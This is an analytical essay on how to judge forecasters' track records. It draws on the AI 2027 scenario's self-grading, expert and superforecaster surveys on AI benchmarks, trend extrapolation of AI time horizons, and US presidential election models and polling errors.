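People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but not significantly. Even a clear difference would have left much of the timelines debate open. Ege Erdil expects human-level machines decades later than Eli Lifland does, and Epoch AI points out that they disagree mainly about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward such machines, which the scores themselves can't settle.

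### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the AI 2027 scenario mainly by the pace of progress. A pace of 1 means that progress has been as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that it has been half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a simplified example. It was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, leading AI companies reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching that value in October, so progress on this measure was about a third of the scenario's pace. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

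To turn a pace into a forecast, the graders stretch the scenario's remaining events. The scenario has full coding automation at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after publication, so

Date of automation = 2025.25 + 1.75/pace

The formula gives December 2027 at a pace of 65 percent, the February 2026 estimate, and the end of July 2027 at 75 percent, the later estimate. It assumes that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. Adjusting for the slower growth moved the date to mid-2028.

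The overall pace depends on how the graders average the paces for individual predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Averaging within categories first gives between 58 and 66 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the second method because they didn't want computing power to dominate, which is reasonable. But going from 58 to 84 percent moves the date of automation from April 2028 to the end of April 2027, almost a year earlier.

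Graders also have to choose which reported score to use. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo recorded 74.5 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, gave the same model 80 percent, presumably from a test with a more elaborate set-up. The score had risen by 19 percent of the predicted amount according to the first figure and 62 percent according to the second.

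For time horizons, it was unclear which prediction to grade. Progress was 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the underlying model that matched the scenario's speed.

The change from 65 to 75 percent reflects both new data and a different list of predictions. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. It had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had gone badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had gone well. The scenario's largest error was its prediction about AI's prominence with the public. The survey measure showed no increase, but AI seemed to the forecasters much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right about AI's prominence,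 but forecasters who can replace a measure after it fails will rarely be judged wrong.

The forecasters may also have graded at least one prediction too harshly. They gave one of their lowest grades to their prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research. They had overestimated that speedup at the start of 2025, before a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said the speedup had grown significantly during 2025 and that the grade was "arguably" too harsh.

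Several of the descriptive predictions have also failed. By August 2026, China had not visibly merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario describes. The lead in the race was also smaller than predicted, at up to two months instead of three to nine.

By November, assessments of the scenario differed widely depending on the measure. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI's speedup of AI progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam found that the scenario's time horizons at 80 percent success were 111 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own internal work and 114 times as long as Google's, a gap of nearly seven doublings in each case.

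Self-grading is much better than no grading. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review, has graded its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits (48 percent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A forecaster can get more hits by making safer predictions, so it is hard to know whether 48 percent is a good result without a probability for each prediction.

### The first results for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The project is due to last three years and repeats some questions, so researchers can use it to study how people revise their forecasts as well as how accurate they were.

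The early LEAP results look like those of 2022. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

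This miss is less striking than it sounds. As a commenter on the Institute's report noted, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five correct answers. The four previous leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved only two that no model had solved before. With 15 problems, the standard error of a score near 33 percent is about 12 percentage points.

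Other questions point the same way, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a number of LEAP forecasts with events through October:

- **Mathematics.** Todd, who is a LEAP panelist and was more optimistic than most of the others, predicted 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40 percent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026.
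- **Time horizons.** Most panelists expected an 80 percent horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. A model reached it in April.
- **Use at work.** Most expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7 percent.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. It was $100 billion by July.

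Todd chose which forecasts to include after seeing how they had turned out, so the list may overstate the pattern. It does include some forecasts that held up. Most forecasters, for example, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. AI company leaders were too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months generally took six to 18 months.

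Even the aggressive AI 2027 scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

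AI Digest's follow-up survey, which opened in January 2026, covers the rest of the year and has no final results yet.

### How many surprises does the record contain?

The dozens of missed forecasts in these studies come from far fewer separate surprises. The first is that language models improved faster after 2022 than nearly anyone expected, which explains the misses on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The second is how quickly models improved at mathematics and programming once companies trained them to reason at length. This explains the misses on the olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and probably the Millennium problem. Revenue growth is a third, though better models surely caused some of it. Someone else might divide these surprises differently, but it would be hard to find ten independent ones.

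The same is true within a single study. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks would have an effective sample size of 1.7. Having 421 respondents makes the median forecast steadier but doesn't increase that sample size, because they were all forecasting the same year's results.

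A high place in such a survey is therefore weak evidence of lasting skill. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but within two months she thought her forecast for software time horizons in 2026 was too low. She may still be an excellent forecaster, but we can't judge that from two years of results, each dominated by one or two developments.

Even when questions cover a much wider range of subjects, it can be hard to tell which group of forecasters is better. In *FutureEval*, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a gap at least that large would arise 93.5 percent of the time if the two teams were equally good. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points, a statistically significant difference.

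The resolved AI questions are enough to reject some forecasts but not to rank the better ones. They are strong evidence against a median forecast of 2054 for a milestone that AI seems to have reached in 2026, and against any forecast that benchmark scores would stay flat. They provide little evidence about whether experts forecast better than superforecasters overall, or whether people with short timelines forecast better than people with long ones.

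### Would a straight line have done better?

In the 2022 tournament, a simple trend rule did at least as well as the median forecast. That result covers all subjects. The rule is harder to test on AI alone, because the result depends on where the trend begins.

On FrontierMath, moving the start of the trend by a few weeks turns a bad forecast of the best score into a very good one. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, so it makes sense to extend the trend in the odds of a correct answer instead of the score. The best score rose from 24 percent after o3's announcement to 40.7 percent at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by 2.2. Another nine months at that rate would give 55 percent. If the trend starts just before o3, when the best score was 2 percent, the odds grew 34-fold in about a year, and nine more months at that rate would give around 90 percent. The actual score in September 2026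 was 94 percent.

Forecasts of time horizons have the same problem. By November 2026, the best model could finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. METR's trend line from 2023 had given a forecast of 37 hours, closer than Cotra's median of 24, but nobody knew in January which of METR's lines would be closest. The lines from 2019 and 2024 had given 19 and 93 hours, each off by more than a factor of two.

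In August 2025, with less evidence than later forecasters had, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of two and a quarter hours, those rates give about 24, 13 and 10 hours by November 2026. All three are too low, but METR later changed its tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. Starting from the revised estimate, the fastest rate gives about 38 hours, so most of that forecast's error came from the original measurement of GPT-5 rather than from the trend.

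On revenue, the survey respondents were already roughly following a trend. Many wrote that revenue would double or triple in 2025, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

The graders of AI 2027 found that events moved at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, but they did not report how a trend rule would have scored on the same 15 predictions. Their result therefore doesn't show whether writing a detailed scenario produced better numbers than extending a trend line would have.

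### Why were the 2022 forecasts so low and some of the 2025 ones so close?

The simplest reason is that the 2022 forecasters had to look further ahead. The olympiad result came about three years after they began, while the 2025 survey covered one year. A forecaster who expects progress to be two thirds as fast as it turns out to be will be four months of progress behind after one year and a year behind after three.

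The tournament's forecasters also had less evidence than people forecasting at the end of 2024, who had seen two more years of rapid improvement in AI. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside AI had used a strong language model.

o3 also gave the 2025 respondents a head start. FrontierMath scores rose from 2 to 24 percent shortly before AI Digest updated its reference figures, so more than half of the climb to 40.7 percent had already happened. The same was true of SWE-bench Verified, where o3 had raised the best score from 55 to 71.7 percent. Some people answered before the update or reasoned from the old figures, but many could start from the new ones. Respondents clearly underestimated only two benchmarks, Cybench and OSWorld, and neither had such a jump.

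Who answered the surveys probably mattered too. The 2025 survey attracted people who follow AI closely and expect it to move fast, and they tend to look accurate in a year of fast progress. LEAP recruited more broadly, and its median expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 was far too low. In 2022, the AI experts also gave the fast outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Todd adds that forecasts in early 2025 were low partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether this would last. Many of Todd's own estimates fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

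Some of the contrast comes from the scoring. The tournament report gives the probability that people assigned to what happened, while the survey analysis compares a median with the result. A forecaster whose median was 10 points off could still have given the actual outcome a low probability if their range was too narrow.

Forecasts haven't always been too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes 111 questions that Metaculus users began answering in 2019, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. It also summarizes a 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was barely a quarter of that. Raising every AI forecast in response to the 2022 tournament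 would have improved 2025 forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

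## Does a good record survive when conditions change?

A forecasting method's record shows how well it worked under past conditions. If those conditions change, the method can do much better or much worse than it did before. In presidential elections, voters and polling have changed, and in 2024 one party changed its candidate less than four months before the vote.

### Steadier voters

The standard deviation of the vote share of the president's party fell from 6.5 points in 1948 to 1984 to 2.9 points in 1988 to 2024. The usual explanation is polarization, since most voters now stay with their party regardless of the economy.

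When election results vary less, they are easier to predict, so an old method can look more accurate even as it becomes less useful. The table compares the errors in Tien and Lewis-Beck's leave-one-out test with the errors from guessing a tie every time.

| Elections | Equation's average miss | Average miss, guessing a tie | Equation's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1984 | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
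| 1988–2020 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The equation's average miss fell by about 40 percent, but its advantage over a guess fell by about 70 percent.

Modelers have tried to allow for this change. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) describes how Gelman, Goodrich and Han revised The Economist's model to reflect the economy's declining influence in a polarized electorate. Nate Silver's dispute with 538 over incumbency was about the same change, but their fundamentals forecasts of Joe Biden's lead were only 0.8 points apart, or 0.4 points of vote share, according to *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*.

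### Polls that err in new ways

When most Americans had landlines, about 60 percent of the people pollsters called responded. Now even a respected poll gets a response from about 1 percent, according to Scientific American's *Why Election Polling Has Become Less Reliable*. Pollsters compensate by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the electorate. In 2016, many did not weight by education and missed some of Donald Trump's supporters. They did weight by education in 2020, but 93 percent of polls still overstated Biden's lead.

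For 2024, many pollsters also weighted their polls by how people said they had voted in 2020. This method would have failed a test on past data, because it would have made polls less accurate in every election since 2004. But in 2024, a group of pollsters who relied on it heavily had lower errors than some others, according to Good Morning America's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump*, an analysis by 538. Those pollsters also reached people in several different ways, so the weighting may not explain their lower errors.

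A forecaster could instead assume that polls will be biased the way they were last time. The table shows two versions of this rule applied to figures from AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling Report Executive Summary* (2025), a review by the professional association of pollsters. Positive numbers mean that polls overstated the Democrats' margin.

| Election | Polls' actual lean | After subtracting the last election's lean | After subtracting the last presidential election's lean |
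|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.1 | −3.0 | |
| 2020 | +4.6 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| 2022 | −0.6 | −5.2 | |
| 2024 | +2.7 | +3.3 | −1.9 |

The first rule doubles the average error, from 2 points to 4. The second reduces the error in both presidential elections, perhaps because some of Trump's supporters vote only when he is running and rarely answer polls. However, it has succeeded only twice, and anyone who proposes it now already knows both results. Over the longer record, polls have underestimated each party about equally often.

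*How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) tested a more detailed correction, which adjusted each pollster's results by that pollster's average error in earlier elections. The average adjustment favored Democrats for 2012 and 2014 and Republicans from 2016 on. In 2020 the correction reduced the average error in swing-state margins by 1.8 points, but in the 2014 Senate races it increased the error by almost 2 points.

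### The candidate who withdrew

Biden left the race on July 21, 2024, after most forecasters had estimated their models for a contest with a sitting president. The deadline for the journal issue where many political scientists publish their forecasts had passed four days earlier, but the editors let authors revise.

The Economist's model had no adjustment for a change of nominee. Gelman, Goodrich and Han assumed that a new nominee would do about as well as the old one, since research suggested that individual candidates have little effect on the presidential vote. In early July, with Biden still running, their model predicted that Trump would get 51 percent of the two-party vote, close to the 50.8 percent he eventually won against Kamala Harris. New polls later moved the forecast away from that result, and by late August the model gave Harris a 60 percent chance of winning.

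Tien and Lewis-Beck kept their simple equation, which predicted 48.1 percent of the vote for Harris, and tried two others that included incumbency. One halved the economy's usual effect because no elected president was running, and it predicted 47.1 percent. The other also rated how close the candidate was to the president, on a scale of 1, 0 or −1. They rated Harris 1 and got 49.1 percent, 0.1 points below her actual share.

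The rating was a judgment call. Tien and Lewis-Beck grouped Harris with Harry Truman in 1948, Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Gerald Ford in 1976, who had all become president when their predecessors died or resigned. Harris was still vice president. A rating of 0, which they gave George H. W. Bush for 1988, would have lowered the forecast to 47.2.

Peter Enns and colleagues, who forecast each state from presidential approval and the local economy, adjusted Biden's approval for the difference between his rating and Harris's. They first tested this adjustment on the 1988 and 2000 elections, in which vice presidents also ran. It reduced the number of states the model got wrong from eight to seven in 1988 and from ten to six in 2000. Their 2024 forecast gave Harris 226 electoral votes and Trump 312, the actual result. Mongrain and Stegmaier report in *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*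 that an average of five state-level models also produced 226 and 312, while methods that relied heavily on polls or on questions about a Biden–Trump contest did worse. Graefe's *The PollyVote forecast for the 2024 US presidential election* gave Harris 276 electoral votes, despite PollyVote's good record.

Predicting the exact Electoral College result is less impressive than it sounds. Trump won all seven swing states in 2024, and results in such states tend to shift together, so a forecaster who correctly expected a small Republican lead could easily have called all seven.

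The most accurate academic forecast of the 2024 popular vote came from Brad Lockerbie, whose model uses voters' pessimism about their finances. He predicted 49.1 percent for Harris, according to his university, East Carolina. His forecast for 2000 had missed by 10 points, so his error in one election was a poor guide to his error in the other.

PsyPost's *A predictive model based on voter expectations explains the 2024 popular vote* describes research on elections without a sitting president on the ballot. It appeared after the 2024 result, so the model's real test will be the next election of that kind.

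### How much old data to keep

A forecaster who thinks conditions have changed can drop the older data. But a shorter record gives rougher estimates. For a trend line through m equally spaced points, each scattered around the line with standard deviation σ, the variance of the estimated slope is

12σ² / (m(m² − 1))

Halving m multiplies this variance by about eight, because having half as many points doubles it and covering half as much time multiplies it by another four.

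Suppose METR measures the leading AI model's time horizon once a quarter for four years, with a scatter of half a doubling. The horizon doubles every six months for the first two years and every four months for the last two, so the true slope rises from 0.50 to 0.75 doublings a quarter. The table shows how well each window estimates the current slope. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

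| Data used | Average estimate | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 quarters | 0.625 | −0.125 | 0.027 | 0.128 |
| Last 8 quarters | 0.750 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The short window is better here. The long one would make a forecast for the following year about 30 percent too low, or half a doubling. But if the doubling time had fallen only from four and a half months to four, the long window would have had a total error of 0.050 and been better. The two are equally good when the earlier doubling time is about five months.

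The forecaster has to judge the size of the change from the same 16 points. At the break-even point, the slopes of the two halves differ by only 1.3 standard errors, so a change can be large enough to justify dropping the old data but too small to detect reliably. Giving the old data less weight instead of dropping it is a reasonable compromise.

Dropping old elections does less harm in one way, because an election model estimates the effect of growth or approval rather than a trend over time. Halving the number of elections would only double the variance of that estimate if the spread of growth rates stayed similar. But election modelers have so little data that even this is a serious loss. In Tien and Lewis-Beck's equation, each point of growth adds 0.78 points to the vote, with a standard error of 0.36. With half the elections, the standard error would be about 0.52. Even if growth mattered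 as much as ever, modelers would usually be unable to distinguish its effect from zero.

### Testing whether an advantage has faded

The econometricians Giacomini and Rossi proposed a more formal way to check whether one method's advantage over another has changed, the "fluctuation test", in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments* (2010). For each outcome, the tester subtracts one method's error from the other's, then averages these differences over a moving window. If the average is ever too far from zero, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the methods were equally good throughout. Because one of the many windows may stand out by chance, the threshold is higher than usual. It is about three standard errors instead of two when each window covers a third of the record.

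In the earlier rolling test of presidential approval against the average past vote, the approval equation's average advantage was 2.2 points from 1980 to 1988, zero from 1996 to 2004, and 1.1 points from 2004 to 2012. These averages don't establish that the advantage faded and then partly recovered, because the differences vary so much between elections that a three-election average would have to reach nearly 5 points to pass the threshold.

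The average advantage over all nine elections was 1.6 points. An advantage of that size would typically reach the threshold only with about 28 elections in each window, or about 84 elections in all, which would take 336 years. Giacomini and Rossi applied their tests to exchange rates, where new outcomes arrive every month. AI forecasts resolve more often than elections, but a few years of them still provide only a handful of independent outcomes.

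### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The best evidence that conditions have changed in AI comes from 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, reports a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

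Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a more careful test of eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. On three measures (the index, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests), a single straight line predicted poorly. The best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

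The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easier. Progress may have sped up only on such tasks. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could be hard to see.

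The date of the change is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum analysis, fits one line and then two joined lines to METR's data, with a penalty for the extra coefficients. Two lines fit better, so the change is unlikely to be pure noise. Repeating the analysis with some models removed at random put half of the estimated dates between February and May 2024, and some as early as the start of 2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI's October date for the same series is consistent with reasoning models having caused the acceleration, but the earlier dates suggest that it began before them.

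How long the faster trend should last depends on its cause. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggested that companies may be quickly expanding new training methods from a very low starting level. Progress would slow once those methods became expensive to expand further. A forecaster who uses only data since 2024 would do well if the change is permanent, but would overestimate future progress if it is temporary.

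### One model ahead of its trend

The same question arose about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether an AI can exploit software flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

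Mythos Preview's lead is probably real, since its interval excludes zero. But people examined this model because it already looked exceptional, and the most impressive of many models will often be above the trend partly by luck. One model also isn't enough to show whether the trend has become steeper or jumped once. Anthropic's Mythos 5, released two months later, was only modestly better. That fits a single jump, but two months is too short to tell.

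The size of the lead depends on what the benchmarks measure. Newer, harder tests showed a gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Early comparisons showed little difference, partly because some testers had an earlier version of Mythos and partly because scores on several benchmarks were already close to the maximum.

Mythos Preview was much less clearly a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. In May, 21 organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's program to secure important software included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so some of the increase probably came from people searching harder. In curl, which is heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

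The comparison also depends on the trend line. The UK government now thinks AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. A model far ahead of the old trend might be close to the new one. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that even a model exactly on trend can have a sudden practical effect. A forecaster could predict benchmark scores well and still be surprised by the models' practical effects.

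### When the measuring instrument changes

AI progress can appear to change because of the test rather than the models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

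Seeing the problems in training inflates models' scores, while faulty tests lower them. The faulty tests may help explain why the best score in 2025 was near 81 percent rather than the 88 percent forecasters had expected.

Analysts can sometimes correct for a ceiling on test scores. ExploitGym's creators estimated that an AI could exploit only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws in this newer hacking test in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as a perfect score. An AI that exploits 52 percent of the flaws would then score 80 percent. The conclusions did not depend much on this choice, but anyone who had forecast a raw score of 90 percent would have predicted something nearly impossible.

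AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has been building harder cybersecurity tests since 2023 to keep up with the models. When harder tests replace old ones, a forecaster's record on the old tests carries over only if the same models have been tested on both sets, so that analysts can put the results on one scale. Even then, the new tests can change the apparent trend, as happened when METR added new tasks.

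### If AI does the research

Any track record is hardest to rely on if AI takes over AI research. People have done most of the work so far, using more and more computing power. If AI systems did that work, each improvement could speed up the next, and the old data would describe a process that no longer exists.

The acceleration of 2024 probably doesn't show how forecasts perform when AI is speeding up AI research. Popst argues that it came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. In October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate is better evidence that the process behind AI progress is starting to change. Nobody yet has a long record of forecasts made under those conditions.

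Some people conclude that past accuracy is now weak evidence of future accuracy. Others argue that forecasters can keep up by re-estimating their trends as data arrive. That works if conditions change slowly enough for forecasters to measure the changes in time. Polarization developed over decades, so modelers had several elections in which to adjust.

Forecasters may not have as much time with AI. In the example above, suppose the doubling time now falls from four months to three. After a year of quarterly measurements, the estimated change in slope would be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. Reaching two standard errors would take seven quarters, and by then the time horizon would have grown 128-fold.

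Past accuracy is still useful for judging forecasts a few months ahead, especially if the past forecasts came from a fixed procedure for updating rather than a single trend line. Such a procedure can be wrong about the current rate and still recover at the next update. Past accuracy is much weaker support for a forecast of what happens after AI automates research. We also can't yet tell from short-run accuracy whose long-run views to trust.

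### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

Forecasters with little data can look at other elections or other technologies. Congressional elections provide far more races than presidential elections. In 2024, the election-analysis site Split Ticket (2024) called 513 of 525 federal races correctly. It missed 8 House races, down from 20 in 2022, after replacing its analysts' ratings with a statistical model. The model may explain the improvement, but the evidence is weak because most House seats are safe and races in the same year share a national swing.

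Other races are more useful for testing a procedure than for estimating how large its errors are. Branstetter and colleagues found that their model was most accurate for presidential races and least accurate for governors' races, which attract fewer polls. Their correction for pollsters' past errors generally helped in Senate races from 2018 to 2022, as it had in the 2020 presidential race, but did not help in governors' races. These results give some reason to use the correction for the next presidential election, but not to expect the same improvement.

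Evidence from foreign elections can also support a general idea without showing what number a model should use. Tien and Lewis-Beck cite research on Latin American democracies which found that the economy has a different effect when the incumbent isn't running. This supports treating Harris differently from Biden, but it doesn't show that growth should have exactly half its usual effect, which is what they assumed for Harris.

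Other technologies are an even less reliable guide to AI. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too little progress in AI but too much in hydrogen and carbon capture, so a correction based on the errors in one area would have made forecasts in the other worse. Computer chips may be the closest precedent for AI improving itself, since engineers have long used computers to design better chips. Even with this feedback, chips followed a fairly steady exponential trend for decades. But people still made the main design decisions, so we can't tell from the chip record what would happen if AI systems made them.

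## Can forecasts be judged before their questions resolve?

Readers can recognize some bad forecasts before the outcome is known. A forecast may contradict itself, change in a predictable direction, or be wrong about an earlier question that bears on the final one. Checking for these faults is especially useful for AI timelines, because the final outcome may be years away. However, a forecast with none of these faults can still be wrong.

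### Contradictions in an election forecast

In September 2020, Gelman and colleagues examined Nate Silver's 538 forecast and found two odd predictions. The 95 percent interval for Joe Biden's Florida vote share ran from 42 to 60 percent. Biden was polling at 52 percent in Florida, a swing state, so it was hard to see how he could lose it by 16 points, as the low end implied. The forecast also gave Donald Trump a 30 percent chance of losing the election if he won California. Almost no state leans further toward the Democrats, so a Trump victory there would almost certainly be part of a national landslide.

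Both predictions suggest that the model's correlations between states were too low. When state errors are only weakly related, they mostly cancel in the national total, so the national forecast comes out too certain. A modeler can fix that by making every state forecast less certain. Suppose the errors in 50 equally large states all have the same correlation with one another, and the national forecast should have a standard deviation of 3 points. Each state's 95 percent interval must then extend 6.6 points either way if the correlation is 0.8, and 9.2 points if it is 0.4, which is about as far as 538's interval for Florida.

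*My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* gives a stranger example from the same model. The model gave Trump a 58 percent chance of winning Alaska if he won New Jersey, a Democratic state, and a higher chance if he lost New Jersey. Gelman thought that such errors about unlikely outcomes did not directly affect the forecast's overall chance of winning the election.

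A few weeks after its release, The Economist's model gave Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote, which its team thought was too high. They found bugs in the code and raised the correlations between states, but the chance fell only to 98 percent.

A more coherent forecast can still be less accurate. In September 2020, 538 predicted that Biden would win about 53 percent of the two-party vote, and The Economist predicted about 54. He won about 52 percent, so 538's forecast was closer even though its tails were less plausible.

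### What a timeline model implies

Timeline models can be inconsistent about the order of milestones. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities between 35 and 65 percent that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. Such an AI could also do AI research, so a forecaster who gives it 65 percent must give a superhuman AI researcher at least 65 percent by the same date. If the forecaster gives the researcher 75 percent, the two probabilities imply that TED-AI arrives before 2028 in 87 percent of the cases where the researcher does. That may be right, but it implies a very fast transition from the researcher to TED-AI, which is easy to overlook when the two probabilities appear separately.

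Adjustments to a model can have similar hidden effects. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. Together, these adjustments shortened the gap between the two medians by about three years. Lifland expected a faster transition because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

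A full distribution also implies how likely the milestone is in any given month, assuming it hasn't happened yet. The table shows these probabilities, calculated from the automated coder forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Monthly chance before the median | Monthly chance after the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
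| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | 1.9% | 0.3% |

(The monthly figures are averages from the 10 percent date to the median and from the median to the 90 percent date.)

Lifland's monthly chance of the milestone arriving falls to about a sixth of its earlier level after January 2030, while Daniel Kokotajlo's barely changes. Lifland's drop is coherent because a milestone that hasn't arrived by 2030 is probably harder than it looked, and because the AI Futures Project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. Anyone who doubts these reasons should also doubt the probability Lifland gives to much later dates.

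Extrapolating a growth trend can show that it is unlikely to last long, but not when it will slow. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. If it kept growing at that rate from roughly $65 billion in September 2026, it would reach $6.5 trillion two years later, more than Germany's annual output. The AI Futures Project therefore assumes slower growth, currently five to seven times a year.

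Extreme inputs can also expose a fault, as when a user gave the April 2025 model a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Another approach is to ask what else would be true if an input were right. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work as much as 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and doubts that its researchers would agree.

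OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this to a speedup of about 1.3 times, which is good evidence against taking the Anthropic polls literally. But 1.3 is probably too low for the total speedup, because the question didn't compare the latest AI with having no AI.

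### How much should a forecast move?

A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next week should raise it now. Under this principle, called the martingale property, today's forecast equals the average of all the forecasts that might be made later, weighted by their probabilities. News can still move a forecast a long way, but the direction should be unpredictable.

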